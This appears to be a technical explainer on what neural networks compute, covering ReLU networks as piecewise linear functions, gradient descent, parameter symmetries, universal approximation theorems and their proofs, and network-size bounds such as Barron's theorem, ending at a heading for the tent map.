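# What neural networks compute as function approximators, and why their behaviour is hard to explain

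## What function does a neural network compute?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its formula contains adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets their values by changing them a little at a time until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Functions made this way can recognise objects in photographs and write text and computer code. Their makers can print out every parameter, but they usually cannot say in plain terms what the function does or why it works on inputs outside the examples.

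The basic design is the *feedforward network*, which passes its input through a series of layers. A layer first applies an affine map: it multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of *weights* and adds a list of *biases*, so that each result is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. It then applies a fixed nonlinear operation to each result separately. The standard simple choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A weighted sum together with its ReLU makes one *unit*, or neuron. The textbook by Petersen and Zech (2024), *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, defines the whole function layer by layer. With slightly simplified indices, and L hidden layers between input and output, it reads:

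$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big) \ \text{ for } \ell = 1,\dots,L, \qquad f(x) = W^{(L+1)} h^{(L)} + b^{(L+1)}$$

Here x is a list of n numbers and f(x) is a list of m numbers. The last layer has no ReLU, so outputs can be negative. The parameters θ are all the entries of the matrices W and the lists b. *Width* is the number of units in a layer, and *depth* is the number of layers (Petersen and Zech count only the hidden ones).

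Without the ReLU, the layers would be pointless. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the one-line calculation for two layers:

$$W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

The right-hand side is a single affine map, and a hundred layers would collapse in the same way.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute difference of two numbers:

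$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

For the input (5, 3), the first unit gives 2 and the second gives ReLU(−2) = 0, so the output is 2. For (3, 5), the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 2, so the output is again 2. The network has nine parameters: four weights into the hidden units (1, −1, −1, 1), two hidden biases (both 0), two output weights (both 1) and an output bias (0).

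The line x₁ = x₂ splits the plane of possible inputs into two regions. On one side, only the first unit is active and the function is x₁ − x₂; on the other, it is x₂ − x₁. Both expressions are linear, so the graph looks like a sheet of paper with one crease.

Every ReLU network behaves like this, with more creases. Around a typical input, small changes leave the same units active, and as long as that holds, each ReLU simply multiplies its number by 1 or by 0. For one hidden layer the formula becomes

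$$f(x) = W_2 D (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. With D fixed, this is an affine map. The network as a whole is therefore *continuous and piecewise linear*: the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, the function is affine on each, and the pieces meet without jumps.

The converse is also true, as *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proved: some ReLU network computes any given continuous piecewise linear function exactly. With one input the construction is easy. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) starts from a straight line with the slope of the first piece and adds one ReLU at every breakpoint, multiplied by the change of slope there. A function that climbs with slope 1 until x = 2 and then falls with slope −1 is x − 2·ReLU(x − 2). (The plain x is itself ReLU(x)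 − ReLU(−x).) With several inputs the building block is the maximum, which *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) writes with three units:

$$\max\{x_1, x_2\} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The first two terms reproduce x₁, and the third adds the amount, if any, by which x₂ exceeds x₁. Further layers can find the maximum of more than two values by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the results. A theorem of Wang and Sun from 2005 shows that adding and subtracting maxima of affine functions produces every continuous piecewise linear function. ReLU networks cannot compute curved functions exactly, but they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation.

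How many regions are there? The textbook chapter *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* counts them for a single hidden layer. With two inputs, each unit folds the graph along a straight line. Two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions. A third line crosses both, which divides it into three segments, and each segment splits one existing region, giving 4 + 3 = 7. For N units and n inputs, the same argument gives

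$$r(N, n) = \binom{N}{0} + \binom{N}{1} + \cdots + \binom{N}{n}$$

provided no folds coincide or line up by accident. (The absolute-difference network has two regions instead of four because both of its folds lie on the same line.) In deeper layers the folds are no longer straight. A second-layer unit receives inputs that are already piecewise linear, so its fold changes direction wherever it meets an earlier one; Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call these folds bent hyperplanes.

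### Images and text as lists of numbers

An image classifier fits this definition. CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs that theorists often use, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the file stores each image as 3,072 numbers (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The ten classes include airplane, frog and truck. A classifier for these images is a function from 3,072 numbers to 10 scores, and its answer is the class with the highest score. For ImageNet, a larger collection, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) uses 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes.

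At these sizes, there are too many regions to list. When a layer of N hidden units has at least N inputs, the counting formula reduces to 2ᴺ. A single layer of 1,000 ReLUs reading a CIFAR-10 image can therefore divide the input space into 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰¹. Many of these regions contain no valid pixel values, and the 50,000 training images can fall into at most 50,000 of them. In the other regions, the network's behaviour depends on how the pieces fit together.

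Language models need one more step, which is to convert text into numbers. A program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each vector has 7,168 numbers. The model accepts up to a million tokens, so a full-length input amounts to about seven billion numbers. The output is one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the input and evaluates the function again. Images can also be part of the input. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a separate network converts a picture into vectors, which are placed among the text vectors in the sequence.

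Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which combine feedforward networks with an operation called attention. For each position in the text, attention takes a weighted average of information from other positions, usually earlier ones, and adds it to that position's vector. The network computes the weights from the vectors themselves. This lets the vector for "it" pick up information about a noun several words back. A transformer block then passes each position's vector through a feedforward part. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes the mixture-of-experts design, in which this part consists of many small networks and each token uses only a few of them. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model uses this design, so it applies only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters to each token.

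Such a model is still a function with adjustable numbers, but it is not exactly piecewise linear. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a smooth operation, SwiGLU, in place of ReLU. The exact theorems about folds and regions hold for ReLU networks and are at best a guide to transformers.

### Training and testing

Training needs examples and a way to score mistakes. For an input xᵢ with desired output yᵢ, a *loss function* ℓ measures how far f(xᵢ) is from yᵢ. With numerical targets a common choice is the squared difference. Classifiers and language models mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer: 0 for complete confidence, about 0.7 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

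$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

*Gradient descent* starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers this loss. The gradient ∇ℒ is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the update as

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

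where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation obtains all the slopes efficiently by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples (*stochastic* gradient descent), and many optimisers also rescale the steps.

Suppose both output weights in the absolute-difference network are 0.5 instead of 1, and the other parameters are correct and stay fixed. For the input (5, 3), the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the target is 2, and the squared loss is 1. The slope for the first output weight is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4. With η = 0.1, one gradient descent step raises that weight from 0.5 to 0.9, which changes the output to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 0.04. The slope for the second output weight is zero because its hidden unit is inactive for this input. That weight therefore stays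 at 0.5, and the network still outputs 1 instead of 2 for the input (3, 5) until it is trained on an example whose second input is larger.

A low loss on the training examples is therefore weak evidence of how well a network does on other inputs. *Training error* is the average error on the examples used to set the parameters, and *test error* is the average error on examples held back from training. For classifiers, both are usually the share of wrong answers. CIFAR-10 reserves 10,000 of its 60,000 images for testing. Theorists treat both sets as independent draws from one unknown source, the *data distribution*, so that test error estimates the error on new draws from that source. A network *overfits* if its training error is low but its test error is high, and *generalises* if the two are close. Test error may not reflect performance on inputs from a different source. If every pair in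 both sets had x₁ > x₂, a network could get every example right and still be wrong on the half of the plane where x₁ < x₂.

### Different parameters, same function

Training adjusts parameters, but what people care about is the function, and the two do not correspond one to one. Two kinds of change to the parameters leave a ReLU network's output untouched, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states both for a single hidden layer. Such a layer contributes a sum of terms a·ReLU(w·x + b), one per unit, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Two units can therefore swap places, provided each takes its incoming and outgoing weights along. A layer of 100 units has 100!, or roughly 10¹⁵⁸, equivalent orderings. The other change is rescaling. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c,

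$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b) = \frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot x + c\,b)$$

In the absolute-difference network, replacing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂)/10 does not change the output. The size of a single weight therefore means little by itself, as does a unit's position in its layer.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that swaps, rescalings and their combinations are the only very smooth transformations that apply to all parameter settings at once and preserve the function. They also measured the redundancy by counting how many representatives are needed for every function that one architecture can compute with parameters of bounded size to lie within a distance ε of one of them. Simple counting gives a number that grows like ε to the power −S, where S is the number of parameters.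 Accounting for rescaling changes the power to −(S − H), where H is the number of hidden units, and they showed that S − H cannot be reduced further. For the nine-parameter design above, S − H is 7. In a wide network the reduction is slight, because rescaling removes only one degree of freedom per unit and a unit may have thousands of weights, so these symmetries alone cannot explain why networks with enormous parameter counts generalise.

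Some parameter settings have further redundancies, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. In the simplest case, a unit stays inactive for every input, so small changes to its weights don't change the function. In another, two units in neighbouring layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect. Their estimates for randomly initialised networks suggest that hidden symmetries become more common as depth grows, and rarer as width and input dimension grow together. This is consistent with the theorem of Deng and colleagues, which concerns transformations that preserve the function at every parameter setting.

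Swapping units matters when comparing two trained networks. Networks that start from different random parameters usually end training with parameters that are far apart, even if they give similar answers. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one network to match those of another. For two independently trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers, they could then move in a straight line from one set of parameters to the other without the loss rising along the way. Much of the apparent distance between the networks came from the order of their units. They also found a case where this method does not work.

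### Four separate questions

An architecture's *capacity* is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its parameters, and it doesn't depend on the training data. Two hidden units can represent the absolute difference, as the formula shows, but one cannot, because a single ReLU is flat on one side of its fold.

A proof that good parameters exist does not show how to find them. Training may not find them, because the loss of a neural network is generally not a convex function of its parameters. The loss can have many local minima, and Petersen and Zech point out that there is no general guarantee that gradient descent reaches the lowest.

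Classical theory bounds the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data by comparing the complexity of the set of functions it can compute, roughly its number of parameters, with the number of training examples. Modern networks often have more parameters than examples, which makes these bounds uninformative, yet the networks predict new data well. According to Simon and colleagues, this mismatch changed how researchers work. They began by proving what simple models can represent and when they generalise, then turned to measuring trained networks, much as scientists study a natural system.

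The remaining question is how to explain the finished function, which complete answers to the other three would not settle. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing in the process is hidden, since anyone with access can record every weight and intermediate value. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory. The same holds for a single trained network. Nine parameters and one fold fully explain the network that computes the absolute difference. In a large network, each output depends on long chains of weighted sums and nonlinear steps, and single units often respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Researchers attribute this partly to superposition, in which a layer stores more properties than it has dimensions. Petersen and Zech therefore describe such models as black boxes even to someone who knows all their weights.

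## Can a neural network represent any function?

A ReLU network cannot represent every function exactly, because its graph has only straight pieces. But a network with just one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided the inputs stay within a bounded region. This result is called the *universal approximation theorem*.

The full statement concerns the *activation function* σ, the fixed nonlinear operation inside each unit, of which ReLU is one example. Suppose σ is continuous and is not a polynomial. Then for every number of inputs d, every closed and bounded region K of d-dimensional space, every continuous function f from K to the real numbers and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a number of units N and parameters aᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ such that

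$$\max_{x \in K}\Big|\, f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \Big| < \varepsilon$$

The function, the region and the tolerance are fixed first, and the network is then chosen to suit them. A smaller tolerance or a different function may therefore require a different network with more units.

The theorem fails without the bounded region. The outermost pieces of a ReLU network with one input are straight lines that extend forever, so the gap between x² and the network's output grows without limit. Such a network can't approximate sin x on the whole line either, because each outermost piece is either flat or unbounded, and so is wrong by at least 1 somewhere. The theorem also requires f to be continuous. If f jumps from 0 to 1, every continuous function is off by at least a half somewhere near the jump. Classifiers have such jumps, since an image is either a frog or not, but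 a weaker guarantee covers them. A network can stay within ε of the target everywhere except on a set of inputs with volume at most ε.

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) reviews several results from 1989, including that last one. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and the team of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White each proved a version of the theorem that year, by different methods. They worked with *sigmoidal* activations, which level off at 0 on the left and 1 on the right. In 1993 Moshe Leshno, Vladimir Lin, Allan Pinkus and Shimon Schocken proved that a continuous activation makes one-hidden-layer networks universal if and only if it is not a polynomial.

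A network with one hidden layer cannot approximate every function if its activation function is a polynomial. For example, if every unit squares its input, the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most 2, however many units it has. On the interval from −1 to 1, every such polynomial differs from x³ by at least 0.25 at some point. Adding layers removes this limit on the degree, because squaring a square gives a fourth power. Sutherland (2025) notes in *Universal Approximation* that deep, narrow networks can be universal even with polynomial activations.

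### A proof for one input

Take a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never larger than M in either direction. The simplest proof uses step units, which output 1 if their input is at least 0 and output 0 otherwise. Divide the interval into N equal parts, where N is M/ε rounded up, and write tⱼ = j/N for the dividing points. Then set

$$F(x) = f(0) + \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \big[f(t_j) - f(t_{j-1})\big]\,\mathrm{step}(x - t_j)$$

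The constant f(0) comes from one further unit that is always on, so the network has N units. As x moves to the right, F stays flat between dividing points and, at each one, jumps by the amount that f changed over the part just finished. The constant and the jumps so far add up to the value of f at the last dividing point. That point is at most 1/N from x, so f has changed by at most M/N since then, which is no more than ε.

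For M = 1 and ε = 0.01, this takes 100 units. Suppose f(x) = x²/2, whose slope on the interval is at most 1. At x = 0.505, the units with steps up to 0.50 are on, and the output is 0.50²/2 = 0.125. The true value is about 0.1275, so the error is about 0.0025. The error is largest near x = 1, where the curve is steepest, but it stays below 0.01 even there.

Gradient descent cannot train step units directly, because a step has slope zero everywhere except at the jump. The proof also works for units that gradient descent can train. A sigmoid unit with an input weight of 1,000 is almost a step, except in a narrow window around the jump. For ReLU units, it is better to connect the values of f at the dividing points with straight lines, using one ReLU for each change of slope. The error is then at most M/(2N), so about 50 pieces are enough in the example.

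For other activations, Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, sketches an argument that starts from two units with small, opposite input weights. If σ is smooth, then

$$\frac{\sigma(\theta + hx) - \sigma(\theta - hx)}{2h} \approx \sigma'(\theta)\, x$$

and the match becomes perfect as h shrinks to zero. Two units can therefore imitate the function x. In the same way k + 1 units can imitate xᵏ, as long as the k-th derivative of σ at θ is not zero, and for a smooth σ that isn't a polynomial there is always a θ at which no derivative is zero. Units can thus imitate any polynomial, and a classical theorem of Weierstrass guarantees that some polynomial lies as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed interval. The output weights, however, grow like 1/hᵏ. With h = 0.01, imitating x³ takes weights of the order of a million.

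### Several inputs

With two inputs x and y, a pair of step units can mark out a strip. For example, step(x − 0.3) − step(x − 0.4) equals 1 when x is between 0.3 and 0.4, and 0 elsewhere. Another pair does the same for y. The sum of the two strips is 2 on the small square where they cross, 1 on the rest of the strips and 0 everywhere else. A step unit in a second hidden layer, with its threshold at 1.5, then outputs 1 only on that square. The same construction works for d inputs if the threshold is d − ½.

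To approximate f, cover the region with such squares and multiply each square's output by the value of f there. The result amounts to a lookup table. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, in Neural Networks and Deep Learning, makes the same comparison. With 100 divisions per input, the table has 10,000 entries for two inputs and 10⁶¹⁴⁴ for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

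The table needs two hidden layers, and when ReLUs replace the steps, it can be badly wrong in thin zones along the edges of the squares. A different argument, which Sutherland gives, avoids both problems. Consider all sums of exponentials of the form

$$a_1 e^{w_1 \cdot x} + a_2 e^{w_2 \cdot x} + \cdots + a_m e^{w_m \cdot x}$$

Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so the product of two such sums is another such sum. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a generalisation of Weierstrass's result, applies to any family of continuous functions that is closed under addition, scaling and multiplication, contains a nonzero constant and includes, for any two points, a function that takes different values at them. These sums form such a family, so one of them lies within ε/2 of f on the whole region. Each exponential depends on a single number, w·x, so the one-input construction can replace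 it with a row of ordinary units. Combining these rows into one hidden layer, while keeping their total error under ε/2, gives a network that is within ε of f everywhere on the region.

Cybenko's proof builds nothing. It assumes that sigmoidal networks are not universal and derives a contradiction. If some continuous function on the unit cube stays a fixed distance away from every network, then a result called the Hahn–Banach theorem provides a kind of test that gives zero for every network but not for every continuous function. The Riesz representation theorem turns this test into an integral against a signed measure μ, which one can picture as positive and negative charge spread over the cube. For every choice of w and b,

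$$\int \sigma(w \cdot x + b)\, d\mu(x) = 0$$

As w and b are multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the sigmoid sharpens into a step, and the equation then implies that the total charge on either side of any flat cut through the cube is zero. The slice between two parallel cuts therefore also has zero charge. Thin slices can be combined to approximate any wave that varies in one direction, such as cos(w·x) or sin(w·x), so the integral of every such wave against μ is zero too. These integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, and a measure whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere is itself zero. The test would then give zero for every continuous function, which contradicts how it was chosen. The argument also covers ReLU, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is sigmoidal. It shows that a suitable network exists but does not give its parameters or size.

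### Deep networks with narrow layers

The classical theorem fixes the depth and lets the width grow. Later work fixed the width and let the depth grow, and found a minimum width below which universal approximation is impossible at any depth. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* that, for ReLU networks with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, this minimum is exactly max(d_in + 1, d_out).

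This formula depends on how one measures the error. Park and colleagues used the Lᵖ norm, which integrates the p-th power of the error over all inputs, so a network may be badly wrong on a small enough region. Their target functions are defined on all of d_in-dimensional space, and the p-th power of each has a finite integral. If the error must be small at every input, the formula no longer holds. For functions that map a number between 0 and 1 to a point in the plane, the formula gives 2, but the same paper shows that the true minimum is 3.

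The construction encodes all the inputs as a single number. Early layers round each input to a fixed number of binary digits and string the digits together. In decimal, for example, the inputs 0.37 and 0.82 would become 0.3782. The middle layers look up this code and replace it with a code for the desired output, and the last layers unpack that code into d_out numbers. The network is again a lookup table, but spread over many layers instead of many units.

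The minimum width also depends on the region the inputs come from. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) finds that a slightly smaller width is enough when the inputs lie in the unit cube. The exact minimum for ReLU networks under worst-case error is still unknown in general. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) lists the best bounds, including one by Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke from 2017 that settles the case of a single output.

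| Error measure | Inputs | Minimum width for ReLU | With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lᵖ norm | all of space | max(d_in + 1, d_out) | 3,073 |
| Lᵖ norm | unit cube | max(d_in, d_out, 2) | 3,072 |
| Worst case | closed, bounded region | from d_in + 1 to d_in + d_out | from 3,073 to 3,082 |

### Transformers and rounded numbers

A transformer turns one sequence of vectors into another, so its universal approximation theorem concerns continuous functions between sequences. Yun and co-authors proved such a theorem in 2020. Proofs of that period relied on the transformer's feedforward parts, so they didn't establish what attention could do by itself. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, proved that two layers of attention with linear maps can approximate any such function on a closed, bounded region. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine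 Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) showed that one layer with a single attention head is enough, again with linear maps.

The proof by Hu and colleagues is based on the idea that attention can imitate a generalised ReLU. A weighted average of z and 0, with weights proportional to e^(5z) and 1, gives a simplified example of how this could work. For z = 2, nearly all the weight falls on z, and the average is 1.9999. For z = −2, nearly all of it falls on 0, and the average is −0.0001. These are almost exactly the values of ReLU(z), which are 2 and 0.

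All of these theorems assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and range, and round the result of each operation. Rounding can break the constructions. For example, a small ReLU network that finds the smaller of two numbers in exact arithmetic can get it wrong when one number is tiny and the other is not. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proves a stronger theorem for floating-point networks than the one for real numbers. For any target function, continuous or not, some network gives the correctly rounded value at every floating-point input between −1 and 1. This is possible because there are only finitely many such inputs, with about two billion possible values for each 32-bit coordinate.

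The result holds even for the identity activation, which leaves its input unchanged. In exact arithmetic, such a network computes a single affine map, but rounding is nonlinear. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 to 0.4 and then subtracting 100 gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100. The same operations turn 0.6 into 1, because 100.6 rounds to 101, so together they act as a step unit.

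Hwang and colleagues focused mainly on *provably robust* classifiers, for which a simple calculation with ranges of numbers proves that no small change to an input will alter the answer. They cite accuracies on CIFAR-10 above 99% for ordinary networks and below 63% for the best provably robust ones. Their theorem shows that if any robust classifier exists, some floating-point network makes the same predictions and is provably robust. The gap in accuracy must therefore come from something other than a limit on what floating-point networks in general can represent, such as the training or size of the networks.

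### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

There is also a theorem about exact representation, which predates the others by three decades. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov, building on work with Vladimir Arnold, proved that functions of one variable and addition are enough to write down every continuous function of n variables on the unit cube:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} \Phi_q\Big( \sum_{p=1}^{n} \varphi_{q,p}(x_p) \Big)$$

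Multiplication illustrates how this is possible, since xy = ½(x + y)² − ½x² − ½y² uses only sums and squares. In the general theorem, the inner functions φ are continuous and the same for every f, and only the outer functions Φ depend on f. For two variables, there are ten inner functions and five outer ones. The formula looks like a network with two hidden layers and a fixed number of units, and it represents f exactly.

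The difficulty is that these functions have complicated shapes. Hutter describes the inner ones as based on the Cantor function, or devil's staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 without jumping although it is flat almost everywhere. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, points out that the outer ones can vary wildly even when f is smooth. The formula limits the number of functions but not how complicated each one is, and an ordinary network would need many units to approximate them. *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, a recent design, keep the adjustable one-variable functions but use smooth ones and more layers. Mukherjee and Talukdar write that no one has yet rigorously compared them with ordinary networks.

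Whether high accuracy requires many units depends on the activation function, as Ismailov (2024) shows in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, although textbooks often add this requirement to the universal approximation theorem. Polynomials with rational coefficients can approximate every continuous function on an interval, and they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One can therefore build a smooth activation function that follows the first polynomial on one stretch of the line, the second on a later stretch, and so on through all of them. A single unit with this activation can approximate any continuous function of one variable to any accuracy, because its bias selects the stretch. For functions of several variables, two hidden layers with a fixed number of units are enough.

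Such a unit would be impractical to train. Its bias acts as an index that selects a function, and two nearly identical functions may have indices that are far apart. Hutter argues that gradient descent, which moves in small steps, would have to cross long stretches of bad approximations to get from one to the other. This trick is impossible with ReLU, because a fixed number of units can produce only a limited number of straight pieces.

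### Does the theorem explain why networks work?

Universal approximation removes one possible obstacle to the success of neural networks, though people sometimes cite it as the reason for that success. A single step unit cannot compute the parity of two bits, because no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The absolute-difference network can do so with its two hidden units, because |0 − 1| is 1 and |1 − 1| is 0. The theorem guarantees that enough units will always overcome such limits for continuous functions on a bounded region.

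Many other methods are also universal. Polynomials are, by Weierstrass's theorem, and so are lookup tables with fine enough cells. Sutherland remarks that decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, can also "do anything", though people say so less often. For example, some neural network and some enormous decision tree both approximate the function that predicts the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. Universality therefore cannot explain why networks do better than these other methods at recognising photographs or writing text.

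The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the network or provide a way to train it. The constructions above set the weights using the value of f at any chosen point, but training must find the parameters from a finite set of examples by following the gradient of the loss.

Universality also does not favour networks that generalise. Suppose that no image appears in both the training and test sets of CIFAR-10. Some continuous function then classifies every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. By the theorem, some network approximates that function closely enough to give the same answers. A larger set of representable functions contains more functions of this kind, so good performance on the test images must come from something that makes training avoid them.

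The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region K. Suppose a network approximates f to within 0.01 for inputs between 0 and 1. Adding one more unit, 1000·ReLU(x − 1), to its output changes nothing for those inputs, so the new network approximates f equally well there, but at x = 2 the two networks' outputs differ by 1,000.

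## How large must the network be, and what does depth add?

The lookup tables behind universal approximation grow exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem called the *curse of dimensionality*. Suppose a function's inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its output never changes by more than the largest change in any one input. With one input, a table of ten cells, each 0.1 wide, keeps the error below 0.1. With ten inputs, each cell is a ten-dimensional cube 0.1 wide, and covering the region takes 10¹⁰ of them.

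No architecture can avoid this exponential growth in size if it has to approximate every function of this kind. Dividing the range of each of the ten inputs into four parts gives 4¹⁰ (about a million) cells. A function can have a bump in every cell, pointing either up or down, and the limit on the slope allows bumps 0.125 high. A network with an error of at most 0.1 must get the direction of every bump right, so the architecture must be able to produce a different function for each of the 2 to the power 4¹⁰ possible patterns. With 32 bits for each of its W parameters, it can produce at most 2 to the power 32W functions, so W must be at least 4¹⁰/32 = 32,768. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the same count gives more than 10¹⁸⁴⁸ parameters. Sutherland makes the general point that arbitrary continuous functions require networks of exponential size.

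### What smoothness buys

Smoother functions have less room for bumps, so smaller networks can approximate them. Suppose that a function of d inputs and all its partial derivatives up to order n stay between −1 and 1. In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that any method with W parameters that approximates all such functions to within ε must satisfy

$$W \ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d/n}$$

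provided the parameters change continuously as the target function changes. The constant c does not depend on ε. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that ReLU networks come close to this limit. His networks have at most C·ε^(−d/n)·(ln(1/ε) + 1) parameters, and their depth grows only like ln(1/ε).

What smoothness buys is the division by n in the exponent. Leaving out the logarithm, the size of the network grows by these factors each time the error has to fall tenfold:

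| Orders of bounded derivatives (n) | 10 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁰⁷² |
| 2 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁵³⁶ |
| 10 | 10 | about 10³⁰⁷ |

Smoothness helps a great deal with ten inputs, but no realistic amount is enough for photographs. The rates also leave out constants, which can be enormous. Yarotsky covers the region with overlapping patches and approximates the function by a polynomial on each. With ten inputs, ten orders of derivatives and an error of 0.1, his formulas give up to 3 × 10¹⁸ small subnetworks, far more than the 10¹⁰ cells of the plain table. The advantage of smoothness appears only at much smaller errors.

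Without the condition that the parameters change continuously with the target, Yarotsky's general lower bound is only ε^(−d/(2n)), the square root of the earlier one. According to *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019), Yarotsky proved in 2018 that very deep networks can reach an error of about W^(−2/d) on functions with a limited slope, so W grows like ε^(−d/2), which is below the earlier bound of ε^(−d) for these functions. The depth of these networks grows in proportion to W, and their parameters must sometimes jump when the target changes slightly, since otherwise the 1989 theorem would rule them out. The exponent still grows with the number of inputs.

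### Barron's theorem

In 1993 Andrew Barron found a class of functions for which the exponent does not depend on d at all. His condition uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a sum of waves:

$$f(x) = \int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega, \qquad C_f = \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

Here ω gives the direction and frequency of a wave, and f̂(ω) gives its amplitude. The number C_f adds up all the amplitudes, counting fast waves more heavily than slow ones. If C_f is finite, then for every N some network f_N with one hidden layer of N sigmoidal units satisfies

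$$\text{average of } \big(f(x) - f_N(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{(2rC_f)^2}{N}$$

where the average runs over a ball of radius r. If 2rC_f equals 1, then 100 units bring the typical error down to 0.1, whether there are ten inputs or 3,072.

The proof uses random sampling, as an opinion poll does. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a mixture of step units facing that direction can reproduce it, and faster waves take more total weight. The whole function is then an average over infinitely many step units, with total weight at most 2rC_f. If we average N of these units drawn at random, the expected squared error falls like 1/N, even though there are infinitely many units to draw from. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Makovoz later improved the rate for the squared error to N^(−1−1/d), which is almost the same for large d.

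Part of the difficulty is in C_f, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, g(x) = 0.64(cos x − cos 3x) always lies between −1 and 1, and so does the product f = g(x₁)g(x₂)⋯g(x_d), which has d inputs. The amplitudes in g add up to 1.28, so those in the product add up to 1.28ᵈ, and C_f is at least √d times that. With 100 inputs, C_f is above 10¹¹, and for r = 1 the theorem guarantees a squared error below 1 only with more than 10²³ units.

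The more inputs a function has, the smoother it must be for smoothness alone to guarantee a finite C_f. Square-integrable derivatives up to some order above d/2 + 1 are enough, which for CIFAR-10 images means derivatives up to order 1,538. Many less smooth functions also satisfy Barron's condition, but one still has to show that C_f is small for the function in question. The theorem also bounds only the average error, not the maximum error.

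### The tent map

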